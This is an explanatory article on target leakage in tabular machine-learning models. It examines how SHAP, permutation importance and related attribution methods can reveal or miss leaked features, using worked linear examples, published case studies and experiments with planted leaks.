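# Why SHAP and feature importance can miss leaked features in tabular models

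## What is a leaked feature, and how should SHAP reveal one?

Target leakage is an error in which a machine learning model learns to predict an outcome from information that won't be available when the prediction is needed. It is common with tabular data, which has one row per case (a patient, a loan, a machine part) and one column per measurement. Data scientists train the model on past cases, whose outcomes have already happened, so the table may include a column recorded after the outcome. The model can then predict the outcome almost directly from that column. Its accuracy looks excellent on past data but falls when the model goes into use and the column is empty.

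Such a column is called a leaked feature (a "feature" is an input column). Data scientists often look for leaked features by charting how much each column contributes to the model's output, most often with a method called SHAP. The number the method assigns to each column is called an attribution, and checking the chart for columns the model should not use is called an attribution audit. A suspicious column near the top of the chart is a warning. Many people also take the absence of one as reassurance, but that inference is much riskier.

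### The test of time

Kaufman and colleagues (2012) give the standard account of leakage in *Leakage in data mining*, written after controversies over leaks in several public prediction contests. They define leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the outcome to predict) that should not be legitimately available. Whether a feature's information is legitimately available depends on timing. If the information did not exist when the prediction had to be made, the feature is leaked, however sensible it looks.

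Whether a feature is leaked depends as much on how the model is used as on the column itself. A blood test from the third day of a hospital stay is a fair input for a model that runs on day four, but a leak for one that runs at admission. Diagnosis codes that a hospital finalises after discharge are a leak for both. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) defines leakage by the prediction time, the target population and the intended use, rather than by a universal list of forbidden variables.

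*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) gives an example that shows a limit of the test of time. A study that predicted hypertension used whether the patient took anti-hypertensive drugs as one of its inputs. For a new patient, nobody has prescribed the drugs yet, so the column fails the test. If the clinic already knows at prediction time that the patient takes them, the column passes, but the prediction is worthless because a doctor has already diagnosed the patient. Kapoor and Narayanan object to the column in both cases. They count it among features that are "not legitimate" and don't divide that category further, since judging legitimacy takes domain knowledge and varies from problem to problem. The test of time is narrower than their category, but a data team can check it against records of when each value entered the database.

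Ordinary validation does not reveal a leaked feature. In cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing, the held-back rows contain the same leaked column, so the model does just as well on them. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) makes this point about what it calls feature-to-target leakage. It uses "target leakage" for something else, and the terms vary between authors.

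### Leaks that have no column

Leakage can also occur when every feature is legitimate. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers, and sorted the errors into eight types. One type is the use of an illegitimate feature. Most of the others involve poor separation of training and test data, such as having duplicate rows or rows from the same patient in both sets, or selecting features on the whole table before splitting it.

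Kapoor and Narayanan found both sorts in a single field when they re-analyzed civil war prediction. Four papers had reported that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, an older, simpler method. One used columns that stood in for the outcome. The other three made mistakes in imputation, the filling-in of missing values. One of these imputed the training and test data together, and two reused a wrongly imputed dataset. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four.

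The difference matters for attribution audits because SHAP and related methods divide a model's output among columns. A leaked column at least has a bar in the chart, while a duplicated patient does not.

Leaks that don't correspond to a column can still be large enough to matter. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) ran 600 paired comparisons on eight datasets. Each pair used the same split and the same type of model, with and without one leak. Sharma measured the difference in ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training data added 1.52 percentage points on average, and selecting features on the whole table added 1.93. Scaling the columns or imputing missing values on the whole table had almost no effect. The effect can be much larger in individual cases. In a constructed example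 from Baygin and colleagues, selecting features before the split gave 93.3% accuracy, which fell to 51.7%, close to chance, when they moved the selection inside the training folds. Sharma left post-outcome columns out of the benchmark, so its figures don't measure the effect of ordinary leaked features.

One of Sharma's leaks falls on both sides of the divide, and it had the largest average effect, at 2.42 points. Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the rows in that category. Sharma applied it to categories drawn at random, which predict nothing. But if the averages include the test rows, each row's own outcome contributes to its encoded value, with a weight of roughly one over the number of rows in the category, and the meaningless column becomes a leaked feature. With logistic regression, the gain was 5.87 points when a category held about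 two rows and 0.61 when it held fifty. Nobody would spot this leak from the column's name, because the original column was harmless and the encoding introduced the leak.

For leaks that do sit in a column, Baygin and colleagues give the symptom as implausibly high performance from one or a few features. An attribution chart ought to be good at showing exactly that. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, made the promise early, with an example from Kaufman and colleagues: a dataset in which the patient ID correlated heavily with the outcome. Staring at the raw data and the predictions would hardly reveal the problem, the paper argued, whereas an explanation would list patient ID among the grounds for a prediction. (The ID itself exists before the diagnosis. What does not carry over to new patients is its link with the disease, so the test of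 time applies to the information in a column and not to the bare value.)

### How a Shapley value divides a prediction

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP by treating the columns of a single row as the players. The payoff is the difference between the model's output for that row and its average output.

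The calculation starts with every column hidden, so the expected output is the average prediction, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value. It then reveals the columns one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the expected output. Since this credit can depend on which columns came earlier, the calculation averages it over every possible order.

A toy model in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows why the order matters. The risk score is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. The four combinations are equally common, so the average score is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, revealing the fever first raises the expected score from 20 to 40, and then revealing the cough raises it to 80, so the fever gets 20 points and the cough gets 40. In the opposite order, the cough gets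 20 and the fever gets 40. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom 30.

In general, for a model with $d$ columns, the Shapley value of column $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all columns, $S$ is a set of columns already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only those are known. The square bracket is the change in the expected output when column $i$ is also revealed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the columns in $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the earlier columns and $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange the later ones, out of $d!$ orders of all $d$ columns.

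The function $v$ is called the value function, and there is more than one way to compute it. A trained model usually needs a number in every column, so it can't be run directly with some of them unknown. The explainer therefore fills in the unknown columns, typically with values from a set of background data such as the training rows, and averages the outputs. It can choose values that are likely given the known columns (observational SHAP) or ignore the known columns (interventional SHAP). The two methods agree in general only when the columns are independent.

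Whichever value function the explainer uses, the attributions obey a sum rule:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. In the toy model, that is 30 + 30 = 80 − 20. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have it, give a missing column nothing, and never lower a column's attribution when a change to the model makes its contribution larger. Local accuracy is encouraging for someone looking for leaks, because the values must account for all of the difference between the prediction and the average. But it constrains only their total and doesn't determine which column gets the credit.

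The number of possible sets doubles with each added column, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact calculation at around 20 columns. A faster method exists for tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees and are a standard choice for tabular data. The algorithm of Lundberg and colleagues takes 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 over 100 columns. That speed probably explains much of SHAP's popularity.

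### From one row to a chart

A Shapley value applies to one prediction, but an audit usually starts from a bar chart of each column's global importance across the whole dataset. Global importance is usually the mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average size of a column's attributions over all rows, ignoring their signs.

Permutation importance gets at the whole dataset by a different route. Shuffle one column among the rows, so that each row keeps everything except its own value there, and see how much worse the model does. The documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, in *Permutation feature importance*, gives the formula as

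$$i_j=s-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_{k,j}$$

where $s$ is the model's score on the intact data and $s_{k,j}$ is its score after the $k$-th shuffle of column $j$. The calculation needs the true outcomes, since it measures lost accuracy. Mean absolute SHAP needs only the model's outputs.

Tree ensembles also have their own importance scores, based on the splits inside the trees. Gain adds up the reduction in error from every split on a column, and split count is the number of those splits. Both take little compute, but both can mislead. Lundberg and colleagues showed this by altering the toy model so that a cough adds 10 points by itself, which makes cough more important than before and more important than fever. But the tree now splits on cough first, and cough's gain (the drop in mean squared error) falls from 800 to 625 while fever's rises from 400 to 800. SHAP correctly ranks cough higher,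 giving the patient with both symptoms 35 points for cough and 30 for fever. Scores based on impurity (how mixed the outcomes are within a branch) are also biased towards columns with many distinct values, according to the scikit-learn documentation. This bias makes a leaked feature harder for an auditor to spot when it is a yes/no flag.

LIME explains one prediction by generating artificial variants of the row, running the model on them, and fitting a simple linear model to the outputs, with more weight on the variants closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

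### The easy case

Suppose a lender's risk score is

$$f=1.0\cdot Z+0.4\cdot A$$

$Z$ is a leaked feature, such as the number of collection calls to the borrower, which start only after missed payments. $A$ is a legitimate feature, such as the debt-to-income ratio on the application form. Both are normally distributed, standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and independent of each other.

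Take a borrower with $Z=2$ and $A=1$, whose score is 2.4. With both columns hidden the expected score is 0. Revealing $Z$ first moves it to 2.0, because the hidden $A$ averages out to 0, and revealing $A$ then moves it to 2.4. In the other order $A$ moves it from 0 to 0.4 and $Z$ moves it from 0.4 to 2.4. So the Shapley value of the leaked column is

$$\phi_Z=\tfrac12\,[2.0-0]+\tfrac12\,[2.4-0.4]=2.0$$

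and that of $A$ is 0.4. The two add up to 2.4, as the sum rule requires. The order made no difference, and it never does for a linear model with independent columns: each attribution is the column's weight times its distance from the mean. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, checked this on three independent normal columns with weights 1, 2 and 3. For a row of ones, the attributions came out as 1, 2 and 3.

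The attribution of $Z$ on any row is $Z$ itself, so the leaked column's bar in the chart is as long as the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable, which is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. The bar for $A$ is 0.4 times as long, about 0.32. The leaked column ranks first, with 71% of the total bar length.

Permutation importance also ranks the leak first, and by a wider margin. Assume the true outcome is the score plus random noise. Shuffling $Z$ replaces each value with an unrelated one, and the difference between two independent standard normal values has variance 2, so the mean squared error rises by 2.0. Shuffling $A$ raises it by $2\times0.4^2=0.32$. The leak therefore leads by about six to one, compared with two and a half to one on the SHAP chart.

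The leak would severely damage the model's predictions in use. A new applicant has had no collection calls, and if the lender's software fills the column with its average, the score shrinks to $0.4\cdot A$ and loses 86% of its variance. But an auditor who sees "collection_calls" at the top of a chart for a default model will ask when the calls take place and find the leak.

### What makes it easy

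The audit succeeds here because the example was set up to favor it in four ways. First, the whole leak is in one column. In a real loan file, the collection calls would appear alongside late fees, a changed account status, and a note from the collections desk, and a model could use any or all of these. According to scikit-learn's documentation, when two columns are correlated and one is shuffled, the model can still get much of the same information from the other, so both appear less important than they are.

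The score also uses $Z$ with the same weight on every row. A mean over all rows suits a column like that, but it is much less suited to a column that determines a few predictions and has no effect on the rest. In a model of mortality risk, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) found medical measurements that had low global importance but were extremely important for particular people. The paper recommends plotting every row as a separate dot so that rare large effects stay visible.

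The column's name also matters, because nothing in the Shapley formula refers to time. If $Z$ were the legitimate column and $A$ the leaked one, every number above would be the same, and the leak would be the short bar at the bottom. SHAP measures how much the model's output depends on a column, but the reader of the chart has to know from the history of the data whether the column's information existed at prediction time. A name like "collection_calls" prompts the reader to check this, but "var_117" probably doesn't, and neither does a name that sounds like a sensible predictor of default.

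Finally, the explainer's artificial rows are realistic. To calculate the expected score when only $Z$ is known, the explainer combines $Z=2$ with values of $A$ from other borrowers. Because the columns are independent, every such combination could occur in real data. If columns are correlated, an explainer that ignores the correlation can produce off-manifold rows, which are artificial rows that do not occur in real data, such as a borrower with twelve collection calls and no missed payment. A linear score extends predictably to such a row, but a tree ensemble has had no training row like it, so its output there can be more or less arbitrary. That output still goes into the SHAP values.

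## How often do attribution charts expose leaks in practice?

Nobody seems to have measured this directly. Doing so would require a large set of models with known leaks and a record of who looked at their charts and what each person concluded. The available evidence consists of two studies in which leaked columns ranked highest, some published models whose leaks authors and reviewers missed, two experiments in which researchers planted leaks, and a few studies of people reading explanations. On the whole, the charts rank leaked columns highly more often than readers recognize the leaks. But the most impressive results come from models in which every column was suspect, so any top-ranked column would have counted as a hit.

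### Charts with the leak at the top

The highest figure comes from a water-quality monitoring dataset. In *AquaSense-ICS*, Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026) audited the first release of their own data, on which a random forest (a type of tree ensemble) classified water as "Good", "Very Good" or "Poor" with 99.8% accuracy. The labels came from a rule that compares eight columns of readings with fixed thresholds, and the model had all eight columns as inputs. It also had twenty altered copies of four of those columns, which the researchers had made by adding noise, rescaling, shuffling and similar operations. Those four columns and their copies held 99.7% of the global SHAP importance across 9,476 test rows. The researchers conclude that SHAP can be used to audit datasets, because it exposed leakage that was not apparent from accuracy alone.

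That result is weak evidence that the chart can detect leaks, because all 28 inputs were either columns that defined the label or copies of such columns, so together they had to get 100% of the importance. The remaining 0.3% went to the other four label-defining columns, which held chlorine and turbidity readings. Anyone who used the chart to decide which columns to drop would have kept those four. When Neji and colleagues removed the copies and retrained the model, it was still 99.0% accurate, and the same four columns now held between 15% and 20% of the importance (under a different variant of SHAP).

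The chart did contain a useful hint. Air temperature and its copies accounted for half of the importance in a model of water quality. Adding humidity and gas resistance, which the sensor also measured in the air above the water, raised the share to two-thirds. A reader who knew nothing about the labelling rule might have found this strange enough to look the rule up. But the researchers already knew the rule and used it to identify the columns that defined the label. Checking whether each feature is available at prediction time would not have helped, because the sensor readings are. The model is worthless because it only recomputes a rule that anyone could apply directly.

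The chart could not show another problem in the same data, because the problem was not in any column. The sensor took a reading every second or two, so a random split puts nearly identical neighbouring readings in both the training and test sets. Neji and colleagues measured the effect on a later release of the data using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model finds each class without raising false alarms, averaged over the classes. A random forest scored 0.976 with a random split, but 0.341 when trained on the earlier readings and tested on the later ones.

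*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which the columns do contain information from after the time of prediction. They are diagnosis codes, which hospitals assign for billing and finalise after discharge. The researchers trained three types of model to predict death in hospital from these codes alone, using 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. The models reached an AUROC (the same measure as ROC-AUC) of 0.971 to 0.976, better than published models that used the same database and had many other kinds of information as well.

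The importance scores made the reason fairly obvious. The random forest ranked a code for palliative care first and one for do-not-resuscitate status second. XGBoost, a popular tree-ensemble method, ranked do-not-resuscitate status first and palliative care fourth. A doctor would see that these codes often record decisions about patients whom the staff already expect to die. In the logistic regression, the code for brain death multiplied the odds of dying by 113. Ramadan and colleagues used built-in scores for the tree models, gain and Gini importance (a score based on impurity), and odds ratios for the logistic regression, so none of these scores was a SHAP value.

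Other entries are much harder to interpret. Superficial injury to the cornea, a scratch on the surface of the eye, was the 17th most important code for XGBoost. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians take the time to record such a minor injury when a patient is fairly stable, so the code could be a sign of low risk. That may be right, but the ranking is based on gain, which doesn't show whether the code raised or lowered the predicted risk. The logistic regression also produced odd rankings. Transient visual loss came fifth (odds ratio 96) and acute sinusitis eighth (37), both above a ruptured abdominal aneurysm (31).

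Acute respiratory failure is a more worrying entry because it is an obvious predictor of death and so looks normal. It ranked second in XGBoost and fourth in the random forest, but its code, like all the others, is finalised after discharge and so is unavailable during the stay. An auditor who removed the codes that looked like leaks would probably have kept this one.

As in the water-quality data, a leak was certain to rank first because the models had no legitimate columns. Ramadan and colleagues left out vital signs, laboratory results and medications to isolate the effect of the codes. Their rankings show that a knowledgeable reader can recognize some leaks by name, but not whether the leaked codes would have outranked good predictors in a model that had both.

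### Leaks that got into print

Ramadan and colleagues also checked how often published models make this mistake. They searched for prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III, sorted them by citations per year, and worked down the list until they had 100. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome during a hospital stay, and 37 of those (40%) used diagnosis codes from the same stay as inputs. The documentation of both databases warns against doing this.

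The review shows that this kind of leak is common in well-cited work and that whatever checks authors and reviewers used did not stop it. It did not record which studies had made or published an importance chart, so the 37 cases can't be counted as failures of attribution audits. The harm must also vary, because a code for diabetes often repeats something the hospital knew on arrival, whereas a code for cardiac arrest may describe the patient's last hour.

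Kapoor and Narayanan's example of a leak was the use of blood-pressure drugs to predict hypertension. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) criticizes a published model that did this. The model used XGBoost to predict who would develop hypertension within the next year, and reached an AUC of 0.870 on data from the following year. In an appendix, its developers ranked the predictors by importance. Five of the top six were lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan, all common drugs for high blood pressure.

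So the leak was visible in the ranking. According to Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues, the paper's main text instead discussed predictors such as demographic features, chronic diseases and mental illness, none of which ranked near the top. The critics suggest that the model may have been finding people who already had hypertension but did not yet have the diagnosis in their records. This is the critics' account, and they could not say how much of the 0.870 depended on the drugs. They asked the authors to publish a new figure that excluded the drugs.

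They did measure the effect of a similar leak in their own data. Their model predicted which COVID-19 patients would go into intensive care, and one of its inputs was mechanical ventilation, which usually begins only after a patient is admitted there. Removing that column lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.64 and precision, the share of predicted admissions that happened, from 0.49 to 0.17.

The hypertension case is only one model, but it is the closest thing here to a real attribution audit of an ordinary leak. The leaked columns had recognizable names and filled most of the top of the importance list, which the authors published, but it took outside readers to object. Testing on a later year did not expose the leak either, because the next year's patients take the same drugs. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues claim that no statistical method can point out leakage, and that finding it requires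 an account of how each predictor relates to the outcome over time. It did take medical knowledge to see what was wrong with the five drugs, but the importance ranking gave very good reason to suspect a leak, so the claim is too strong if it means that statistics can't raise a suspicion.

### Leaks planted on purpose

Nobody can be sure of having found every leak in a real model, so researchers can add leaked columns themselves and check whether attribution identifies them. In September 2026, Upendra, Dorais and colleagues did this in *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* with 20 columns computed from the outcome. Some were exact copies of the outcome in numbers or text. Others were noisy copies that matched it in 50% to 90% of rows, and one was blank in half of the rows. Some columns had names that revealed the leak, while others had meaningless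 names and values.

The data came from relational databases, which hold several linked tables. Fourteen of the leaks went into the main table, which has one row per case, three into a table one link away, and three into a table two links away. The model was of a recent kind, pretrained on many databases. It predicts outcomes in a new database from labelled examples included in its input, without further training.

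The leaked columns were present in the labelled examples but missing from the rows whose outcomes the model had to predict, much as a leaked column is empty when an ordinary model is deployed. So the leaks tended to lower the test score, whereas a leaked feature in an ordinary test set raises it.

Upendra and colleagues scored the columns with Integrated Gradients, an attribution method for models whose output changes smoothly with the input. It starts from a baseline input $x'$, here all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$. Along the way it records how sensitive the output is to each input:

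$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attribution of input $i$ is therefore its distance from the baseline times the output's average sensitivity to it. For the lender's score $f=1.0\cdot Z+0.4\cdot A$, the sensitivities are 1.0 and 0.4 everywhere on the line, so the borrower with $Z=2$ and $A=1$ gets attributions of 2.0 and 0.4, the same as with SHAP. The two methods can differ for nonlinear models. The researchers approximated the integral with 12 points. They also replaced the model's last stage with a simple linear classifier, which was easier to differentiate, so the attributions describe this modified model and may not match what the full model used.

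To decide which scores were suspicious, they took the logarithm of each column's score, measured how far it was above the median for similar columns, and flagged the extreme ones. The cutoff rose with the number of columns, reaching about 3.4 robust standard deviations above the median for 128 columns.

The clearest test used three leaks in the main table. In the results below, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen leaked column scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. The last column shows how much the leaks changed macro-F1.

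| Task | AUROC | Leaks flagged | Legitimate columns flagged | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| user-ignore | 0.987 | 3 of 3 | 16 | −0.252 |
| user-repeat | 1.000 | 3 of 3 | 16 | −0.096 |
| study-outcome | 0.991 | 2 of 3 | 0 | −0.065 |
| user-clicks | 0.911 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.000 |
| user-visits | 0.911 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.000 |

The ranking was good, with an AUROC above 0.9 on all five tasks, but recall, the share of leaks that the cutoff caught, ranged from 0 to 1.0. A chart can therefore place leaks near the top without making them stand out from nearby columns.

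The two zeros are less damning than they look. On those tasks the leaks did not change the model's score at all, even though a simple decision tree could predict the outcome perfectly from the same columns when it had them in both training and testing. The information was there, but there is no sign that the model used it. Attribution is supposed to measure use, so it is hard to call this a missed leak. (The same score doesn't quite prove that every prediction stayed the same.)

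In the study-outcome task, the cutoff did miss a leak. It flagged two leaks in text form but not the third, an exact numerical copy of the outcome, which ranked sixth among 120 columns. Removing the two flagged columns did not change the score, but removing all three returned it to the clean level. Upendra and colleagues suspect that columns with similar information split the credit, which left the numerical copy below the cutoff.

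On the first two tasks, the rule flagged 19 columns, but 16 were false alarms. It had also flagged 17 columns in the same database before the researchers planted any leaks. Removing those 17 from the clean data cut macro-F1 on user-ignore from 0.722 to 0.622. An auditor who got this result on a real dataset couldn't tell from the scores alone whether there were three leaks or none.

With all 20 leaks present at once, recall was 0.45 and 0.50 on the first two tasks, 0.25 on study-outcome, and 0 on the others.

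Most auditors look at the top few bars rather than applying a statistical cutoff. A companion paper under the same main title, by Upendra, Meyer and colleagues (2026), tested something close to this on 13 tasks and several versions of the model. With three leaks in the main table, at least one ranked among the top five columns in 88% of runs. With all 20 leaks, the figure was 94%.

In the setting with three leaks, about one column in twenty was leaked, so five columns picked at random would include a leak roughly a quarter of the time, far below the 88%. With all 20 leaks, about one column in four was leaked, and random picking would succeed about three-quarters of the time, so the 94% is a smaller improvement over chance.

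When a leak was in a linked table, it appeared among the top five features in 12% of runs if the table was one link away and in none if it was two links away, which is no better than luck. But these leaks usually had little effect on the model. In several tasks, the software's time filter had removed the linked rows that contained them. It is therefore unclear how well attribution would find a distant leak that had a larger effect.

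The companion paper also compared Integrated Gradients with two alternatives. Mutual information measures how strongly a column is associated with the outcome, without using the model. Leave-one-column-out removes each column and measures the change in the model's score. For leaks in the main table, the AUROC was 0.906 for Integrated Gradients, 0.866 for leave-one-column-out and 0.689 for mutual information. Leave-one-column-out came first on AUPRC, which gives more weight to the top of the list. Attribution therefore had a clear advantage over mutual information, but not over leave-one-column-out.

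The companion paper also tested leaks that nobody had planted. The task was to predict one field in a database of sales records, such as the delivery terms of an order, but the labelled examples also contained other fields meant as prediction targets. These fields lowered the average macro-F1 from 0.362 to 0.293. Removing the columns that attribution had flagged raised it only to 0.294.

These results come from an unusual type of model and an attribution method other than SHAP, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of how SHAP would perform on an ordinary tree ensemble. The percentages also don't measure whether a person looking at the top five columns would recognize the leak, and a high ranking is useful only if they do. Some of the planted leaks were strings of meaningless characters under a meaningless name.

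### What readers make of an explanation

*Interpreting Interpretability*, the best-known study of data scientists using SHAP, dates from 2020. Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each column, so a user can inspect it directly.

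The researchers had hidden several problems in the data, one of which works like a leak. They replaced the ages of 10% of the people with high incomes with 38, the average age in the dataset, and left the ages of people with low incomes unchanged. An age of 38 was now partly a sign of high income, and the model's predictions jumped at that age. This can happen in real data when someone fills in missing values with the average and the values are missing more often for one outcome than for the other.

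The researchers asked participants directly about the relationship between age and income, and gave them credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Four of the 11 participants earned that credit. Three noticed a problem with two education columns that held the same information. On average, participants caught 2.5 of the six issues in the study. They were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

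Some users saw the jump and accepted it. One GAM user remarked that age 38 had the strongest positive influence on income and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A more careful SHAP user ran separate tests on the data, found that they agreed with the chart, and then reported full confidence. But the false ages were in the data, so any analysis of the same data would also reflect them.

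Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. About half of them saw charts with the column names rearranged so that the least important columns appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to say they suspected a problem with the data or the model. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready for deployment than not. Only 1.9% could accurately describe what the scores in the global importance chart meant.

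The written answers show how easily people explain a strange result. One participant, who had seen the genuine SHAP charts, approved of the model's higher predictions for widowed people because "they are more likely to inherit assets". A thoughtful person can find a plausible reason like this for nearly any column that predicts an outcome, including a leaked one. Experience helped somewhat, as people who had worked with machine learning for longer gave the model lower ratings for deployment. But the spike in the late thirties worried one participant with two months of experience, while another with four years saw no red flags.

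The participants did not know what they were looking for, and that matters here. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with images in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious signal is something in the input that correlates with the outcome in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. In one dataset, they stamped a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. They confirmed that the models had learned such signals by adding one to new images and checking that the prediction changed.

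They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to judge whether a model that recognizes dog breeds was fit for use. Some saw one of three kinds of explanation, including a heat map of the important pixels, and a control group saw only the predictions. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Without the warning, none of the explanations helped people detect the problem. With the warning, heat maps still didn't help. The only explanation that did was one that measures how much the model depends on a concept the user has named in advance, and it helped only with visible signals.

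Adebayo and colleagues also compared heat maps from affected and unaffected models by computer. The heat maps could confirm that a model used a visible signal, such as a tag, if the inspector knew about the signal and looked at images that contained it. They did worse when the signal was a blurred background, and they sometimes highlighted a signal that the model did not use.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to tables. A leaked column should be much easier to spot than a blur because a column, unlike a pixel, has a name. But the column in the census study was called "Age", which gave no reason to suspect it. Neither study tested the simplest case, a leaked column near the top of a SHAP chart with a name that suggests the leak. The hypertension model comes closest, and its developers evidently passed over the drugs.

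*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) studied people using SHAP charts to make decisions. Its 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, carried out 3,735 case reviews using five datasets that covered fraud, credit risk, income and maternal health. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, decided whether the case was risky and said how confident they were. In most conditions, they also saw a bar chart of Shapley values with short written reasons, while some cases had no explanation, for comparison. Each chart used one of eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in the unknown columns.

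None of the eight versions improved decision accuracy over having no explanation, but explanations consistently made people more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues treat this as a warning of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Their participants were judging cases, not looking for leaks, so the result doesn't give a detection rate. It does make an auditor's feeling of reassurance weak evidence, because the charts in this study raised confidence without improving accuracy.

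## What happens when a leak is spread over correlated columns?

In the easy case, the lender's whole leak was in one column, but a real loan file would record the same missed payments in several. These columns are correlated, so each is a proxy for the others, which means it carries much of the same information. When a model uses several of them, they share the leak's attribution. Every bar in the chart can then be short even though the leak still determines most of the prediction.

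### Five copies of the same leak

The arithmetic is simplest when the columns are exact copies. Suppose the lender's table contains $k$ identical copies of $Z$, perhaps because someone joined several tables that each held the call count. The legitimate column $A$, the debt-to-income ratio, is unchanged. The lender fits the score with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

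The penalty settles how the copies share the weight. Any set of weights that adds up to 1 gives the same predictions, so the data can't favor one set over another. But a single copy with a weight of 1 has a penalty of $1^2=1$, while five copies with a weight of 0.2 have a penalty of $5\times0.2^2=0.2$. Ridge regression therefore divides the weight equally. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved that identical columns get equal weights under any strictly convex penalty, which includes ridge. The rule in *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* is that each of $k$ identical columns gets $1/k$ of the weight that one would get alone. If the penalty is light, the score becomes

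$$f=\frac1k Z_1+\dots+\frac1k Z_k+0.4\cdot A$$

The earlier borrower had $Z=2$, $A=1$ and a score of 2.4. With five copies, the score is unchanged, but each copy now has an attribution of $0.2\times2=0.4$, the same as the debt-to-income ratio. The observational and interventional versions of SHAP agree here. In the observational version, the first copy revealed gets the full 2.0 and the others get nothing, but each copy comes first in a fifth of the orders, so each averages 0.4.

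Over the whole dataset, $A$ has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.32 and a permutation importance of 0.32. The leak's figures depend on the number of copies:

| Copies of the leak | Mean absolute SHAP of each copy | Mean absolute SHAP of all copies together | Permutation importance of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
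| 10 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

With three copies, the legitimate column ranks first. With five, its bar is twice as long as any leaked column's. The leak still accounts for 71% of the total bar length, as it did when it was in one column, but an auditor who looks only at the longest bar sees a sensible predictor of default.

Spreading a leak over several columns shrinks each column's permutation importance faster than its SHAP importance. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) proved in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* that, for a linear model with normally distributed columns, shuffling a column with weight $\beta$ raises the mean squared error by $2\beta^2$ times the column's variance. Dividing the weight by five therefore divides the importance by 25, from 2.00 to 0.08, which is a quarter of the legitimate column's 0.32. The five SHAP bars still add up to 0.80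 because of the sum rule, but the five permutation scores add up to only 0.40, even though shuffling all the copies together would raise the error by 2.00.

Dropping one copy and retraining is an even worse test, because the other four copies each get a weight of 0.25 and the model loses no accuracy. Leave-one-column-out, which did about as well as attribution in the planted-leak experiment, would give every copy a score of zero, even if there were only two.

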